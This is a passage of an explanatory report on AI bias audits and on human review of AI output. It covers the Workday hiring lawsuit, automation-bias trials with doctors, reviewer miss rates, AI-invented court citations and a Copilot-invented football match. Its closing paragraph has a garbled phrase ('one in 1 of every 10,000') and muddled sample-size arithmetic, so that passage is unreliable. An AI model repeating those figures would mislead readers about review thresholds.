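In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal bar for this step was low. People aged 40 or over who had applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to BriefGlance's *AI on Trial* (2026).

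HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026, as two appeals courts had held, that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. The judge ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss parts of the case on 6 March. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* concludes that the order changed little.

In June the judge let further claims against Workday proceed under California law. Workday had argued that the law did not cover people outside California who applied for jobs outside the state. The judge answered that the company could be liable for conduct at its California headquarters, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

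None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. To prove disparate impact, the applicants will need the software's results for large numbers of real people, which Workday and its customers hold. The lawsuit may therefore produce better evidence about a hiring product than any of the audits described here.

### Which results are reliable

Several teams using different methods found that models from 2024 and 2025 favored women and minority applicants, so the finding is well supported. The preference may already be fading, since GPT-5.4 mini and the five models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested showed no significant gap. But Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, as did the earlier tests whose results Karvonen and Marks overturned by adding company details. Someone should repeat the more realistic test, with those details, on current models before employers treat the problem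 as solved.

The absence of a racial gap in pain treatment is also fairly convincing for the models and cases in that audit. It says much less about a hospital product that reads whole records, where race may be linked to gaps in past care, as it was in the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Omar's team plans to pilot models in hospitals to measure their effect on real care, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*

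Few of these audits tested a finished product, though those of the police algorithm and ChatGPT Health did. The hiring studies all tested general-purpose models, not a commercial screener as an employer had set it up. They also used paired tests, which are not designed to detect disparate impact. In medicine, neither the Scout trial nor Ontario's purchase of AI scribes required results by race or sex, so they also left open whether the tools have a disparate impact.

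## Whether human reviewers catch the errors that remain

Many AI systems make too many mistakes to run unattended, so most rules and vendors rely on a person to check the output. The US memo M-25-21 requires human oversight of high-impact uses, and the London practice that filed a false diabetes diagnosis had a staff member review every summary. How much this protects people depends on how many errors the reviewers miss. In studies of medical documents, reviewers have missed from about one in eight errors to nearly three in four.

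### The arithmetic of review

If 2% of an AI system's drafts contain a serious error and reviewers miss 40% of those errors, 0.8% of the final documents (0.02 × 0.40) will contain a serious error, or 80 in every 10,000. Without review, the number would be 200.

| Drafts with a serious error | Share that reviewers miss | Errors left per 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 80 |
| 1% | 40% | 40 |
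| 1% | 80% | 80 |
| 0.1% | 40% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 8 |

Reviewers may become less careful as a model improves, because they find errors less often. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60% of them, a reviewer finds one in about every 83 drafts. If only 1 draft in 1,000 contains a serious error, a reviewer with the same catch rate finds one in about every 1,700. A doctor who checks 20 drafts a day would then go about four months between finds, and would come to see checking as a waste of time.

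In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a target object in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a discharge summary is a different task, so the size of the effect of rarity may differ.

If a new model halves the error rate but the reviewers' miss rate doubles, just as many errors reach patients, as the first and third rows of the table show. A large improvement in the model still helps, because at the lowest error rate shown, even reviewers who missed everything would let through only 10 errors in 10,000. But a hospital with such a model should not count on review for much more protection.

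### Trials of doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias affects even people trained to look out for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

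Doctors with error-free recommendations chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those who received some faulty ones. These averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in the other three was about 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

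The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether doctors would do better without AI. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) included a group without AI explanations. Among its 111 medical students, misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Experienced doctors might lose less accuracy because they have more knowledge to check an explanation against.

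Fluent text makes the problem worse because readers often take good writing as a sign of care. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, describes a trial in which well-written summaries of invented research persuaded acute-care doctors to act on them. Errors from older speech-recognition software were easier to notice, since a misheard word often produces an obviously odd sentence. *For the record*, a review of dictation tools, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people had checked the notes, but errors that common would have kept the reviewers alert.

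### What doctors catch in AI drafts

The clearest evidence on language models comes from a trial in a paediatric emergency department, described in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents that either staff assembled from standard templates or a language model drafted. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of those drafts before signing.

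| Error in the AI drafts | Number found by the researchers | Corrected by doctors | Left in the final document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 16 |

Across both kinds of error, doctors missed 20 of 44, or 45%. The sample is small, so the true share of wrong expansions that doctors catch could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 50%. Even so, the difference between the two rows is too large to attribute to chance.

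This may be because the doctor has just seen the child and remembers that nobody mentioned a rash. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because the abbreviation does appear in the record. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and each looks natural in a medical document. The doctor has to go back to the original note to catch the error.

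The researchers rated no discrepancy in the 117 final documents as seriously consequential. But only 58 of the documents were AI-drafted, so the true rate of such discrepancies in AI-drafted documents could be as high as about 5%. Families in both groups understood the instructions about equally well.

Doctors correct many details in AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found frequent changes to names, drug doses and test details. But the number of edits is a poor measure of the errors that remain, because a doctor can reorganise three paragraphs and miss a wrong dose in the fourth. Omissions are even harder to catch, since the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page.

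Messages to patients pose a similar risk. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025), 20 primary care doctors answered simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained deliberate errors. The doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

Review can still improve a document considerably. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomised eye doctors in Kyoto to edit AI drafts or write from scratch, and 17 completed the work. Each wrote two documents for six invented patients. Assessors who didn't know the source gave the unedited AI drafts the lowest marks and, on most measures of quality, preferred the edited drafts to the documents doctors wrote alone. The trial was small, and the hospital's eye department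 had helped develop the software.

Editing can also make AI-drafted notes less complete. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, describes a South Korean study in which six emergency doctors worked on 50 cases. The AI drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness before editing and 4.23 after, while notes the doctors wrote by hand scored 4.03.

### Reviewers and group bias

Reviewers may also fail to notice bias that affects individual decisions. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians by giving them advice from deliberately biased models. One model tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. Showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly help, although this could reveal that the model relied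 on irrelevant areas.

Human reviewers can also add bias to a fair system. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 10% of qualified women. Recruiters then review the rejections and reinstate half of the wrongly rejected men but only a quarter of the wrongly rejected women. Their review lowers the error rate for both groups, but to 5% for men and 7.5% for women. An employer therefore has to compare groups on both the tool's recommendations and the final decisions.

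AI output for some groups gets weaker review because few reviewers have the knowledge to check it. A doctor who can't read Somali can't check whether an AI translation gives the right dose. *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) compared how linguists, clinicians and family caregivers judged translated discharge instructions in six languages, including Somali, Armenian and Bengali. A hospital that offers translations in all six needs reviewers who can read each one, or human review will protect only some of its patients.

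### Invented court cases and an invented football match

Doctors often lack an independent source to check AI output against, but anyone can look up whether a court decision exists. Even so, courts keep receiving filings that cite cases invented by AI. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, lists the resulting court decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an early example from June 2023, a lawyer had relied on case law that ChatGPT made up.

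The database contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 12 October 2026 the total had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI, how many lawyers removed invented cases in time, or how many fakes went unnoticed. Part of the increase may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully. The cases do show that a reliable source prevents errors only if someone consults it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a US court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. It also cites research that found hallucination rates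 of 17% to 33% in specialised legal search tools, so lawyers can't meet such a rule just by buying one of these tools.

British police made a similar mistake over a football match. In autumn 2025, authorities in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had supported the ban with a report that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, which never took place. In January 2026 the chief constable told MPs that the nonexistent match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and that until days earlier he had thought it came from a Google search. The report contained other evidence, so the authorities might have imposed the ban anyway. But checking a list of past fixtures would have quickly exposed the error, and the people who approved the report didn't know that a chatbot had supplied part of it.

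### What Article 14 asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

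The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. That exception could remove the second check in some of the cases where a false match does the most harm.

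The article doesn't say what share of errors reviewers must catch. The doctors in Pakistan had the training and were free to ignore ChatGPT, so they would have met much of the article's description, but its wrong advice still lowered their scores. A provider could therefore satisfy the wording with a warning, a training course and a stop button. A better reading of "effectively" would require evidence that overseers find errors in practice, but regulators or courts would have to adopt it.

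### Four ways to improve review

Links to sources make checking quicker. At NYU Langone, a New York health system, junior doctors changed a smaller share of AI-generated discharge summaries, but the senior doctors who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the hospital responded by linking every fact in a summary to its source. The links should help reviewers catch an invented blood test, because its link would lead to no supporting record. They help less with omissions, which have no link to follow, and a tired reader may take a row of links as a sign that somebody has already checked the summary. The Scout trial found no loss of accuracy with a tool that had such links, but it did not test a version without them.

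A warning about a particular output seems to work better than general advice to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors considered six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on assessments by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The light will also be green when all the models share a mistake, which may make that mistake harder to catch.

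Planting errors on purpose keeps reviewers alert and measures how well they do. Airport software already adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener it has done so. In later laboratory experiments, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the number of missed targets by giving volunteers short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback. A hospital could plant a wrong dose in an occasional draft, provided the software removes it before the document leaves the ward. The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If the paediatric hospital had planted only unsupported additions, its doctors would have appeared to catch about four errors in five, even though they missed most of the wrong abbreviations.

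A second reader can catch what the first one misses, as the senior doctors at NYU Langone did. If two readers each miss 40% of serious errors independently, both miss only 16%, and the 80 errors per 10,000 documents in the earlier example fall to 32. But some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each reader misses 10% of the easier half of the errors and 70% of the harder half. Each still misses 40% overall, but both miss 25%, which leaves 50 errors. The second reader may also relax after seeing the first one's signature, so it is better if neither knows what the other decided.

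All of this takes time, so workload matters. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, so a doctor with 20 notes a day would spend an hour and a half on editing. If the hospital bought the tool to save that time and fills it with more patients, review will suffer. Limiting the number of drafts per shift would prevent this, although there is little direct evidence for any particular number. Extra time also doesn't guarantee good review, since the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case.

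### How to tell whether review works in a given setting

A hospital that relies on review should measure what its reviewers miss. Independent doctors can take a random sample of AI drafts, mark the errors, and check which errors remain in the signed versions. Staff should review the drafts during ordinary shifts, without knowing which ones the hospital will sample.

This works while errors are common. At an error rate of 2%, 5,000 drafts contain about 100 serious errors, but at 1 in 1,000 it would take 100,000 drafts to find as many. When errors are rare, the hospital can plant them instead. If it plants 100 and the reviewers miss no more than four, it can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 10% of errors of that kind. It needs separate results for invented content, wrong details and omissions, and for patients whose notes are harder to check, such as those who need an interpreter.

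The hospital should also compare the reviewed documents with unedited drafts and with documents that staff write alone, as the Kyoto trial did. If the reviewed documents are no better than the drafts, the review causes delay and adds no protection. If the reviewed documents are worse than those staff write alone, the hospital should stop using the tool for that task.

The measured miss rate then determines how often drafts may contain a major hallucination. Suppose the hospital will accept one in 1 of every 10,000 signed summaries, and its reviewers miss 40% of the major hallucinations in drafts. Then no more than 1 draft in 4,000 may contain one. Showing that the drafts meet this limit takes about 12,000 drafts without a major hallucination, four times as many as the limit of 1 in 1,000 required.
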